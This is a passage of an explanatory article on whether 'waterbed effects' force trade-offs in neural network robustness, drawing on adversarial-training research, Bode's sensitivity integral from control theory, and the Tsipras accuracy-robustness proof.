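# Are There Waterbed Effects in Neural Network Robustness?

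## What a waterbed effect in a neural network would be

A waterbed effect is a gain in one place that forces a loss in another, just as a waterbed pressed down on one side rises on the other. The name comes from control engineering, where a result Hendrik Bode published in 1945 implies that a feedback system that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Since about 2018, machine-learning researchers have reported that a neural network trained to withstand one kind of change to its input is often weaker against another kind, or less accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers still dispute whether anything forces these losses.

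Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, give a simple case. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, adding random noise to every pixel during training. On test photographs with shot noise, the grain that a camera produces in poor light, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 67.7% for an ordinarily trained network. In simulated fog, its accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary network. Perhaps any network that handles noise this well must do badly in fog, or perhaps the loss comes from this particular training method and a better one would avoid it.

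### Scores, boundaries and attacks

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A classifier turns this list into a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The inputs for which "cat" and "dog" tie for the highest score form the decision boundary between those two classes. Changing an image moves it through the space of possible images, and the classifier's answer changes when the image crosses the boundary. The distance from an image to the boundary depends on the direction in which the image moves. A waterbed effect would mean that pushing the boundary farther away in one direction brings it closer in another.

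The distance to the boundary depends on how steeply the scores change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so it is an upper limit on the function's steepness. Suppose the cat score leads the dog score by 2, and this lead has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Then no change to the image smaller than 0.2 can close the gap. A small constant helps robustness, but a network needs some steepness to tell cats from dogs.

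An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The threat model is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make, and it determines what counts as "slightly". Most threat models cap the size of the change at a perturbation budget, ε, and size can be measured in several ways. For example, an attacker might change the brightness of the pixels in a four-pixel picture by +0.1, −0.2, 0 and +0.2.

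- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.2.

If instead one pixel changes by 0.3 and the others stay the same, all three norms are 0.3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can spread a change over several pixels, as in the first example, but can't make this single large change. The reverse is true for an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 0.3.

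In real images the difference is much larger. The photographs in the fog experiment come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images with 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers each. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, test CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 12, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 in every number has an ℓ1 norm of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. An attacker with the ℓ1 budget can move twelve numbers all the way from 0 to 1, about thirty times further than the ℓ∞ budget allows. The ℓ∞ attacker adds a faint haze and the ℓ1 attacker adds a few glaring dots, so it is at least plausible that resisting both is harder than resisting either.

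Some threat models don't use a norm to limit changes to pixel values. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Fog involves no attacker, but we can still ask whether protecting a network against something else makes it perform worse on foggy images.

### Training for robustness and measuring it

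Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the worst change the threat model allows. Union accuracy counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under all of several threat models, so the attacker can use whichever one works on that input. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the separate robust accuracies, and it can be far lower. A model with 60% robust accuracy against each of two attacks has a union accuracy of 60% if both attacks cause errors on the same images, and 20% if they cause errors on entirely different images.

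Adversarial training, the most common defence, means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the change and S the threat model. The loss L increases as the network does worse on the image, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and brings the result back into S if it falls outside. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the loss under the true worst-case change ends up close to zero,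 no change in S will fool the network on the training images. But the formula doesn't cover changes outside S. Training against ℓ∞ changes therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to ℓ1 changes, rotations or fog, and the network may become better or worse at handling them.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. If the attack is weak, the robust accuracy they report is too high. This can happen through gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because gradient-based attacks get no useful signal from it. Tramèr and Boneh traced one case on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black. Their network, trained against ℓ∞ changes, had learned filters that respond to a pixel only above a brightness threshold. An ℓ1 attacker can change individual pixels enough to cross that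 threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so a gradient-based attack gets no signal to do so. The network scored well against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but attacks that use no gradients succeeded. Gradient-based tests alone would therefore have missed a weakness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, which is where a waterbed effect might appear after ℓ∞ training.

The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks run one after another, one of which uses no gradients. It still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. For one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3% under an ℓ2 budget, and Scionis and colleagues' ensemble lowered it to 15.5%.

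### Three readings of the claim

Machine-learning papers have borrowed the control engineers' phrase loosely. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, call the loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training a classic "waterbed effect" between precision and robustness. They argue that adversarial training reduces accuracy in general, but they identify no total that stays fixed, as the integral in Bode's result does. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) uses similar imagery without the phrase, describing training that improves accuracy but "inevitably erects steep walls" along auxiliary dimensions, where small changes then do damage. Such claims can mean at least three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

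**A fixed total.** The most demanding reading requires a conservation law, an exact equation in which some total of sensitivity stays fixed whatever the design. Control theory has one, which the engineer Gunter Stein named "conservation of sensitivity dirt", according to *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019). A law for networks would have to specify the total, for instance sensitivity summed over all the spatial frequencies in an image. Lowering the sensitivity at one frequency would then raise it elsewhere by a calculable amount. A proof would establish such a law, and equal totals in networks with very different training would be good evidence for it. Two networks within the law's scope with different totals would refute it. The plain sum of all sensitivities cannot be the same for every network, because a network that gives every image the same scores has zero sensitivity throughout.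 Any workable law must therefore restrict the networks it covers, perhaps to those of equal accuracy.

**A lower bound under stated conditions.** In this sense, a waterbed effect means that for certain data and threat models, no classifier can bring some combination of errors below a given value. Tramèr and Boneh proved such a bound for an artificial classification task, on which any classifier's error rates under an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack average at least one half. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues make a related argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), writing that there "may exist an inherent tension" between robust and clean accuracy.

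A bound forces a trade-off only on classifiers that have already reached it. If a classifier's error rates under the two attacks are 70% and 60%, the average is 65%, and a better classifier could lower both. If they are 40% and 60%, the average is at the 50% bound, and lowering one error rate must raise the other. An experiment cannot overturn a correct proof of such a bound, but it can show that the bound has little relevance to real photographs. A single network that matched the best specialised networks on both attacks would show this for the budgets tested. A shortfall that persisted through better methods, more data and larger networks would be evidence that the bound is relevant. Tramèr and Boneh themselves warn that the distributions in such proofs are much simpler than real data.

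The loss may be **a side effect of the training method**, produced by a particular procedure but not inevitable. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) made an early complaint of this type in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, writing that adversarial training "tends to exacerbate other vulnerabilities" of a model. The natural test is to change the method and see whether the gain remains without the loss. Yin and colleagues did so with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, and got 78.3% accuracy with shot noise and 94.6% in fog, better than the ordinary network on both. This is strong evidence against any law under which every gain with noise lowers accuracy in fog. It doesn't rule out a lower bound, because noise training reached 92.3% with shot noise, and a network at that level might still have to lose some accuracy in fog. The side-effect reading is also hard to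 refute by experiment alone, because the next method may work however many have failed. Only a proof that applies to the real data would rule it out.

### Two comparisons

The claim that a robust network does worse on some other threat needs a baseline. One possible baseline is an undefended network, trained in the ordinary way. Another is a specialist network, trained only against that other threat. The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions, as this table of imaginary accuracies (in per cent) shows.

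| Test | Undefended network | Network trained against ℓ∞ | Specialist for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| ℓ1 attack | 5 | 25 | 65 |
| Fog | 90 | 75 | 93 |

Under the ℓ1 attack, the network trained against ℓ∞ changes beats the undefended one by 20 points and trails the specialist by 40. In fog it trails both. Only the fog result is a loss in the everyday sense, because someone who replaced the undefended network with the robust one would get worse results than before. Under the ℓ1 attack they would get better results. Falling short of the specialist still matters if one network has to face both attacks, and it may reflect a real limit, but it does not show that gaining robustness to ℓ∞ changes reduced robustness to ℓ1 changes.

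Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments show the same disagreement. Under their ℓ1 attack, the undefended network got nothing right and the ℓ1 specialist got 66.2%. The network trained only against ℓ∞ changes got at least 16.4%, its union accuracy over the two attacks. So ℓ∞ training gave the network some ℓ1 robustness but left it up to 50 points short of the specialist. Recent measurements show gaps of similar size. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, one ℓ∞-trained classifier scored 66.5% under ℓ∞ and 9.1% under ℓ1. An ℓ1-trained classifier scored 52.0% under ℓ1. The two classifiers come from different research groups and differ in more than the threat they were trained on, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the choice of threat affects ℓ1 accuracy.

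Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, turned the specialist comparison into a metric called the competitiveness ratio, which is a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of the best model for that attack. In the ℓ1 row of the table above, the ℓ∞-trained network has a ratio of about 38 and the undefended network a ratio of about 8. Researchers still report the metric, for example in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), and it is a sensible way to rank defences. But a ratio of 38 doesn't show whether training helped or did harm unless it is compared with the undefended network's ratio.

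Comparing against an undefended network has a weakness too. Strong attacks often drive its accuracy to 0%, and a defended network cannot score lower than that. Losses therefore show up mainly on clean images, on corruptions such as fog, and at attack budgets small enough that the undefended network still classifies some images correctly. The choice of budget also matters for other reasons. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found that training against strong elastic distortions, which warp an image by moving its pixels, lowered accuracy against all the other attack types they tried. They add that the effect cannot be seen by testing at any single budget, and they do not say whether accuracy fell relative to an undefended network or to one trained on milder distortions. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget for 20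 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking, so a loss reported at one budget may shrink or reverse at another.

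## Bode's integral: the proven limit in feedback control, 1945 to now

Control engineers can prove a waterbed effect instead of inferring it from test scores. Bode's theorem covers systems that use feedback to correct their own errors, and its proof shows which assumptions the effect depends on.

### Feedback and the sensitivity function

A feedback loop measures a system's output, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. For example, a car's cruise control measures the speed and opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill. The cruise control is the controller, and the car is the plant, the engineers' term for the system being controlled. The hill is a disturbance, and a good controller keeps its effect on the speed small.

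The theorem applies to loops whose plant and controller are both linear and don't change over time. In such a loop, a sine-wave disturbance causes a sine-wave error at the same frequency, and only the size and timing of the wave change. A transfer function gives the change in size and timing as one complex number for each frequency ω. The loop transfer function L describes the change over one full trip around the loop, through the controller and the plant.

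Let d be the error that the disturbance would cause without feedback, and e the error that remains with it. The loop feeds back a correction of size Le, so e = d − Le. Solving for e gives

e = S d, where S = 1/(1 + L).

The magnitude of the sensitivity function S is the factor by which feedback scales the error at each frequency. Feedback cuts the error to a tenth where |S| is 0.1, leaves its size unchanged where |S| is 1, and doubles it where |S| is 2.

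Feedback makes errors larger when its corrections arrive late. A correction that lags by half a cycle pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. L is then negative, and S grows as L approaches −1.

In most engineering models, L is a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s, and setting s = iω gives its value at frequency ω. The roots of the numerator are the zeros of L, and the roots of the denominator are its poles. Each pole p corresponds to a motion that the system makes when left alone, which changes over time t like e^(pt). This motion dies away if the real part of p is negative and grows if it is positive, in which case the pole is called unstable. A stick standing upright on someone's palm has an unstable pole, because a small tilt grows until the stick falls.

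### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose that L has no unstable poles and at least two more poles than zeros, and that the loop is stable once the feedback is on. Bode proved that

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from 0 to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks errors and positive where it enlarges them, so the two areas must cancel exactly. Halving the error over some band of frequencies, for example, requires doubling it over another band of the same width, or enlarging it by less over a wider one. Wan, Li and Hovakimyan (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations*, credit the version for unstable loops to Freudenberg and Looze, who published it in 1985. If L has unstable poles p₁, p₂ and so on, then

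∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

The right-hand side is positive, so the feedback must now enlarge errors more than it shrinks them.

The usual proofs integrate ln S around a large half-circle in the complex plane. Emami-Naeini and de Roover, in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, found a more elementary route that only requires keeping track of the poles. Write L as N/D, where N and D are polynomials. Then S = D/(D + N). The roots of D are the poles of the loop before the feedback is closed, and the roots of D + N are the poles afterwards. At each frequency, |S| is therefore a product of fractions |iω − p|/|iω − q|, one for each old pole p and new pole q. For real poles, the logarithm of one such fraction has the integral

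(π/2) × (|p| − |q|),

and for complex poles the same holds with real parts, once they are added up in conjugate pairs. For stable poles, |p| is the rate at which a motion dies away. The whole integral is thus π/2 times the total decay rate before feedback minus the total decay rate after it.

If D has degree n, the coefficient of sⁿ⁻¹ in D fixes the sum of its roots. When L has at least two more poles than zeros, N has degree n − 2 or less, so adding N to D does not change that coefficient. Feedback can therefore move the poles but cannot change their sum. If all the old and new poles are stable, the total decay rate stays the same and the integral is zero. An unstable pole p enters the sum with a positive sign, so the stable poles after feedback must have a smaller total decay rate, and the integral increases by πp.

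Emami-Naeini and de Roover also prove the formula for plants with several inputs and outputs. S is then a matrix, and ln|det S| replaces ln|S|, summing the logarithms of the amplification in independent directions. A designer can therefore move sensitivity between directions as well as between frequencies, and only the total over both is fixed.

### A worked example

Take the loop L = k/(s(s + 1)), a simple model of a motor that turns an object to a chosen angle. The number k is the gain, which sets how hard the controller reacts to an error. The loop has poles at 0 and −1 and no zeros, so the integral must be zero for every positive k. Substituting s = iω gives

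|S|² = ω²(ω² + 1) / ((k − ω²)² + ω²).

This is below 1 exactly when ω² is less than k/2. The table compares gains of 1 and 4, with frequencies in radians per second.

| | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shrink at frequencies below | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Size of S at a frequency of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Area over which errors shrink | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Area over which errors grow | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Largest size of S | 1.47 | 2.28 |
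| Frequency of the largest S | 1.17 | 2.11 |

The higher gain leaves slow disturbances a quarter as large as the lower gain does, and it reduces disturbances over twice the range of frequencies. But it more than doubles a disturbance at a frequency near 2. The poles after feedback are −0.5 ± 0.87i at the lower gain and −0.5 ± 1.94i at the higher one. Their sum is −1 in both cases, as it was before feedback. The higher gain makes the motor swing faster, but the swings take just as long to die away.

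### Limited bandwidth

Gunter Stein pointed out that the integral does little harm by itself. The frequency axis is infinite, so a designer could spread the amplification thinly over a very wide range. The k = 4 loop has an area of 2.34 to spread. Spread evenly over 100 radians per second, it would raise |S| to only 1.02, too little to matter, but over 2 radians per second it would raise |S| to 3.2.

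Motors, valves and sensors respond only up to some frequency, and above it the engineer's model of the plant stops being accurate. The range in which the controller can act reliably is called the available bandwidth. Spreading the amplification over all frequencies would take far more bandwidth than this, and *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* describes such a design as rarely practical. With a fixed bandwidth, the amplification has to fit in the part of the band not used for suppression, and |S| develops a high peak there.

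An unstable plant needs bandwidth even if the controller suppresses no disturbances. An upright stick with an effective length of one metre has an unstable pole at about 3.1 per second, so its Bode integral is about 9.8. If the controller can act only up to 10 radians per second, the geometric mean of |S| over that range must be at least 2.7. Doubling the bandwidth lowers this to about 1.6.

Some plants rule out spreading even in theory. These have a zero z with a positive real part, which often means that the plant first moves the wrong way when the controller pushes it. For a real zero z and one real unstable pole p, the integral carries a weight that fades at high frequencies:

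∫ ln|S(iω)| × z/(z² + ω²) dω = π ln|(z + p)/(z − p)|, taken over all positive and negative frequencies.

About 94% of the weight lies at frequencies below 10z, so moving the amplification far above that does little to help. Because the total weight is π, the peak of |S| must be at least |(z + p)/(z − p)|. This lower bound is 3 if the zero is twice the pole and 11 if it is 1.2 times the pole.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use a person balancing a stick to show how large these limits can be. They treat the eye, brain and hand as a linear loop with a delay that they put at about 0.3 seconds. For a stick of negligible mass and an effective length of one metre, their formula implies that the loop must amplify errors in what the person sees by a factor of at least 2.6 at some frequency. For a stick a quarter as long, the minimum is 6.6, because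 a shorter stick falls faster. If the person looks at a point half a metre up the longer stick, the loop gains a zero with a positive real part and the minimum rises to about 15. These minimums apply to any linear controller with this delay, however well it has learned the task. Anyone can check with an extendable pointer that a shorter stick or a lower gaze makes balancing harder.

### Speed, and a gap in the law

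In Emami-Naeini and de Roover's formula for a stable loop, the integral depends only on how much faster the system's motions die away with feedback than without it. If feedback raises the total decay rate, the integral is negative and feedback shrinks errors more than it enlarges them.

That cannot happen when L has two more poles than zeros, but it can when L has only one more. Their example is L = (s + 1)/s². The poles before feedback are both at 0 and the poles afterwards add up to −1, so the integral is −π/2. A simpler loop, L = k/(s + 1), shows the gap more plainly. Its sensitivity satisfies

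|S|² = (ω² + 1) / (ω² + (1 + k)²),

which is below 1 at every frequency for any positive k. There is no waterbed effect at all, and a higher gain improves matters everywhere. Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang (2022), in *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems*, give a general formula that covers both cases. In the notation used here, it subtracts π/2 times the limit of sL(s) as s goes to infinity from the usual right-hand side. With two more poles than zeros that limit is 0, and for k/(s + 1) it is k.

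Engineers can seldom use this gap, because it requires the model to be right at arbitrarily high frequencies. A real sensor or motor adds a lag, and each lag adds a pole. If a fast sensor adds a pole at −100 to the loop k/(s + 1), the law applies in full and the integral returns to zero. The amplification then appears at frequencies too high for the simple model to describe. Whether a waterbed effect exists can therefore depend on a lag that looks negligible over most of the frequency range.

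Ariaei and colleagues also extend the theorem to controllers that use fractional powers of s and to loops with infinitely many unstable poles. The formula keeps the same form if L falls off fast enough at high frequencies and the sum over the poles converges.

### Controllers of any kind, including neural networks

The sensitivity function exists only for linear loops. A neural network controller is nonlinear and can turn a sine wave into a mixture of many frequencies, so Bode's original theorem places no limit on it. Zang and Iglesias in 2003, and Martins and Dahleh in 2008, extended the limit to nonlinear controllers by replacing transfer functions with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is. Their results require only that the controller be causal, meaning that its output does not depend on future inputs.

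Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, prove a bound of this type that is easy to apply. Time runs in steps. At step k the controller produces an action z, a random disturbance d adds to it, and the sum e = z + d enters the plant. Fang and Zhu call e the error signal. In the long run, its root-mean-square size satisfies

size of e ≥ Λ × 2^h / √(2πe₀), with e₀ = 2.718…

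Here h is the entropy, in bits, of the current disturbance given all earlier ones, which measures how unpredictable it is from them. Λ is the product of the magnitudes of the plant's unstable poles, or 1 if it has none. In a system that moves in steps, a pole λ multiplies a motion by λ at each step, so it is unstable if its magnitude is above 1.

The formula simplifies when the disturbance values are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then 2^h equals √(2πe₀), and the bound is Λ. No controller, including a neural network of any size, can make e smaller than the disturbance itself if the plant is stable, or smaller than 2 if the plant has an unstable pole at 2. A linear controller already reaches the second limit. If the plant's state doubles at each step, subtracting 1.5 times the state gives an e of exactly 2, with |S| equal to 2 at every frequency.

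A controller can do better against a predictable disturbance. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the last plus a small random change, with the overall standard deviation still at 1. The unpredictable part then has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the bound for a stable plant falls to 0.44. A controller that learns the pattern can cancel the predictable part.

The proof has three steps. First, the controller's action depends only on earlier disturbances and the starting conditions. Someone who knew all of these could compute the action and would be uncertain about e only because of the new part of d, so the entropy of e is at least h. Second, if the plant is unstable, e must also carry information about the plant's starting state, at a rate of at least log₂|λ| bits per step for each unstable pole λ, which raises the entropy further. Third, a signal with a bell-shaped distribution has the smallest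 root-mean-square size of all signals with a given entropy, so the lower limit on the entropy of e implies a lower limit on its size.

The assumptions are weak. The plant must be linear and unchanging, the controller must be causal and keep the plant's state from growing without limit, and the disturbance must be independent of the starting conditions. The disturbance can have any distribution, and the controller can be any function, random or not. In *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019), the same researchers also let the plant be any causal system, which removes the factor Λ but leaves the rest of the bound unchanged. The paper explicitly applies the result to deep learning and reinforcement learning. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, and the bound already covers all of those functions.

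Fang and Zhu show that a linear controller cannot reach the bound when the disturbance follows a bell curve and the goal is to keep the largest error small, rather than the root-mean-square error. Only a nonlinear controller could, so a neural network might do better than any linear one in this case.

A waterbed effect forces a loss at one frequency in return for a gain at another, which a lower limit on the overall error doesn't do. Wan, Li and Hovakimyan (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems*, describe a version that does. In place of |S|, they use the square root of the ratio of the plant input's power to the disturbance's power at each frequency. This quantity makes sense even when the controller is nonlinear. For a linear plant and any causal controller that keeps it stable, the integral of its logarithm is at least π times the sum of the plant's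 unstable poles.

The equality in Bode's theorem has become an inequality. With a stable plant, a neural network must enlarge disturbances at least as much as it shrinks them, and a poor one may enlarge them more. The result requires that the signals be stationary, meaning that their statistics don't drift, and that the disturbance follow a bell curve. A network that keeps learning while it controls the plant may break the first condition. If it does, the integral is undefined, but the limits on information remain.

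These theorems limit how well a network can reject disturbances it cannot predict. They don't cover whether someone could fool the network by altering a few pixels in its camera image. Two networks could control a plant equally well, both at the bound, and still differ greatly in how easily adversarial examples fool them.

### Adversarial training for controllers

Lee, Zhang, Hassani and Matni have studied a closer relative of the machine-learning problem by bringing adversarial training into control. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, start from a linear plant whose state x changes at each step according to

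x(next) = A x + B u + w + δ.

The matrices A and B describe the plant, u is the controller's action, w is random noise, and δ is a push chosen by an adversary who sees everything up to that moment. The cost is the average of the squared state plus the squared action, with weights the designer chooses. The nominal controller minimizes this cost when there is noise but no adversary, while the robust controller minimizes it when the adversary makes the worst pushes a fixed energy budget allows. Lee and colleagues ask how much higher the robust controller's cost is than the nominal controller's when there is no adversary, which corresponds to the loss of clean accuracy in a classifier.

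This problem has an exact solution, unlike the training of a neural network. A formula gives the adversary's best push, so a weak attack cannot make the controller look better than it is. The best controller against the adversary is linear when it measures the whole state. The extra cost therefore does not come from a poor training method or too simple a controller.

To measure the cost, Lee and colleagues replace the adversary's fixed budget with a penalty of γ² per unit of energy, so a smaller γ means a stronger adversary. They prove upper and lower limits on the extra cost, both of which shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴ as γ grows. The upper limit depends on controllability, which is how far the controller's actions can move the state in each direction. It rises if they can hardly move the state in some direction. The lower limit depends on how strongly disturbances can affect the system while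 the nominal controller is running.

For a plant whose state is a single number, with A, B, the noise and both weights equal to 1, the nominal controller's cost is 1.618. The robust controller's cost is 0.0016 higher when γ² = 20 and 0.032 higher when γ² = 5. Halving γ therefore multiplies the extra cost by about 20, near the factor of 16 that the 1/γ⁴ rule gives for weak adversaries. If γ² stays at 20 and B is halved, so that each action moves the state half as far, the extra cost rises to 0.031, again about 20 times as much. The extra cost is small in all of these cases, but it depends as much on the plant as on the adversary.

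A similar trade-off appears in estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. The standard tool, the Kalman filter, gives the best estimate when the noise is random and bell-shaped. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, let an adversary alter the measurements within an ℓ2 budget. They relate the damage to observability, which is how strongly each part of the state shows up in the measurements. If some part produces only a weak signal, a good filter has to amplify that signal to estimate it, which also amplifies the adversary's changes. Reducing the amplification makes the filter less fragile but also less accurate.

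Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, combined control and estimation by studying a controller that must act on incomplete measurements. They simulated a simple two-part system in which one parameter sets both controllability and observability. When both were poor, the trade-off was worse than with poor controllability or poor observability alone. They also simulated balancing a pole by sight, and the trade-off grew more severe as the point of gaze moved down the pole. This matches what Leong and Doyle derived by a different method for human stick balancing.

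The formulas predict the direction of these effects better than their size. In one estimation example where the state is a single number, the lower bound closely followed the true loss in performance, but the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The proofs for control cover an adversary that is penalized for the energy it uses. Lee and colleagues only conjecture that the same pattern holds for an adversary with a fixed energy limit, although their simulations support it.

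These results establish a trade-off that no cleverer method can remove, and its size depends on measurable properties of the system. They are not conservation laws, because the performance given up for robustness has no fixed total and can be close to zero in a plant that is easy to steer and observe. If neural networks behave in the same way, the sensible question about a given task is how large the trade-off is, since it could exist and still be too small to matter.

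### What the law needs

Bode's law is stronger than these trade-offs, and it holds because three ingredients are present together.

- **Linearity or causality.** In a linear loop, S describes the response to every disturbance, and the poles determine S completely. For other controllers, causality takes over much of this role, because a controller that cannot see the future cannot cancel what is new in a disturbance. The price of the wider scope is an inequality in place of an equation.
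- **A fixed total.** The designer can choose the controller but cannot choose the value of the integral below a limit that the plant sets. In the loop k/(s + 1), where the total falls as the gain rises, the waterbed effect disappears.
- **A limited place to put the excess.** Available bandwidth turns a harmless accounting rule into a high peak. A controller that acts in time steps has a limited range of frequencies from the start, because it cannot respond to anything faster than half its sampling rate.

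An image classifier has no feedback loop and no order in time, so a conservation law for classifiers would need substitutes for all three.

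## Accuracy against robustness: the 2018 proof and the 2020 reply

For image classifiers, the first proofs that a gain in one property forces a loss in another concern clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. For example, Tsipras and colleagues used standard training on CIFAR-10 to produce a network that classified 92.2% of clean test images correctly, but none under an ℓ∞ attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. With adversarial training, accuracy under the attack rose to 41.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.6%.

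In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues proved that gaining robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy on one artificial task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image data lack the property that makes this loss unavoidable.

### An artificial task

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features.

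- The first feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features equals ηy plus random noise, where η is a small number and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features shrinks the noise to 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.03, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

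An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look as they would for the opposite label, so their average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

### The proof

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem states that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

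δp/(1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η. The classifier can be any function of the features. The proof needs only the attack just described, because a cleverer attacker could only do more damage.

The weak features as a group point to one class, and the first feature points to the same class or to the other one. Two numbers describe how a classifier behaves:

- α is how often it answers against both when they point to the same class.
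- β is how often it sides with the first feature when they conflict.

On clean data the weak features always point to the true class. With probability p the first feature does too, and the classifier is wrong only if it answers against both. With probability 1 − p the first feature points the other way, and the classifier is wrong if it sides with it. Therefore

clean error = pα + (1 − p)β.

Under attack the weak features point to the wrong class. With probability p the first feature is still right, and the classifier is right only if it sides with it. With probability 1 − p both point to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only if it answers against both. Therefore

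accuracy under attack = pβ + (1 − p)α.

If the classifier follows the first feature when the features conflict, it makes errors on clean data but avoids them under attack. It cannot treat the two cases differently, because an attacked example looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose first feature is wrong.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pβ + αp²/(1 − p). This is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p when p is at least one half. A clean error of at most δ therefore limits the accuracy under attack to δp/(1 − p).

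With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature achieves this.

Classifiers can also reach the limit between these points. Suppose a classifier follows the first feature in a random fifth of the cases where it conflicts with the weak features, and follows the weak features in the rest. With enough weak features, its clean accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 19%. For a classifier at the limit, each further point of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. This is a waterbed effect, and more training data cannot remove it, because the proof covers even a classifier designed with full knowledge of the probabilities.

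The effect disappears if p is 1, since the first feature then gives perfect accuracy with or without an attack. It also weakens quickly if the attacker's budget is small compared with η. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still give the right label 97.7% of the time under attack, and adding more weak features would bring accuracy close to 100% with or without an attack.

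Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. They then used ordinary training on only the most informative pixels and gradually added less informative ones. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, as in the artificial task. (Tramèr and Boneh later adapted the task to two attacks.)

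### TRADES: choosing a point on the curve

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method around the conflict. It is called TRADES, and it starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

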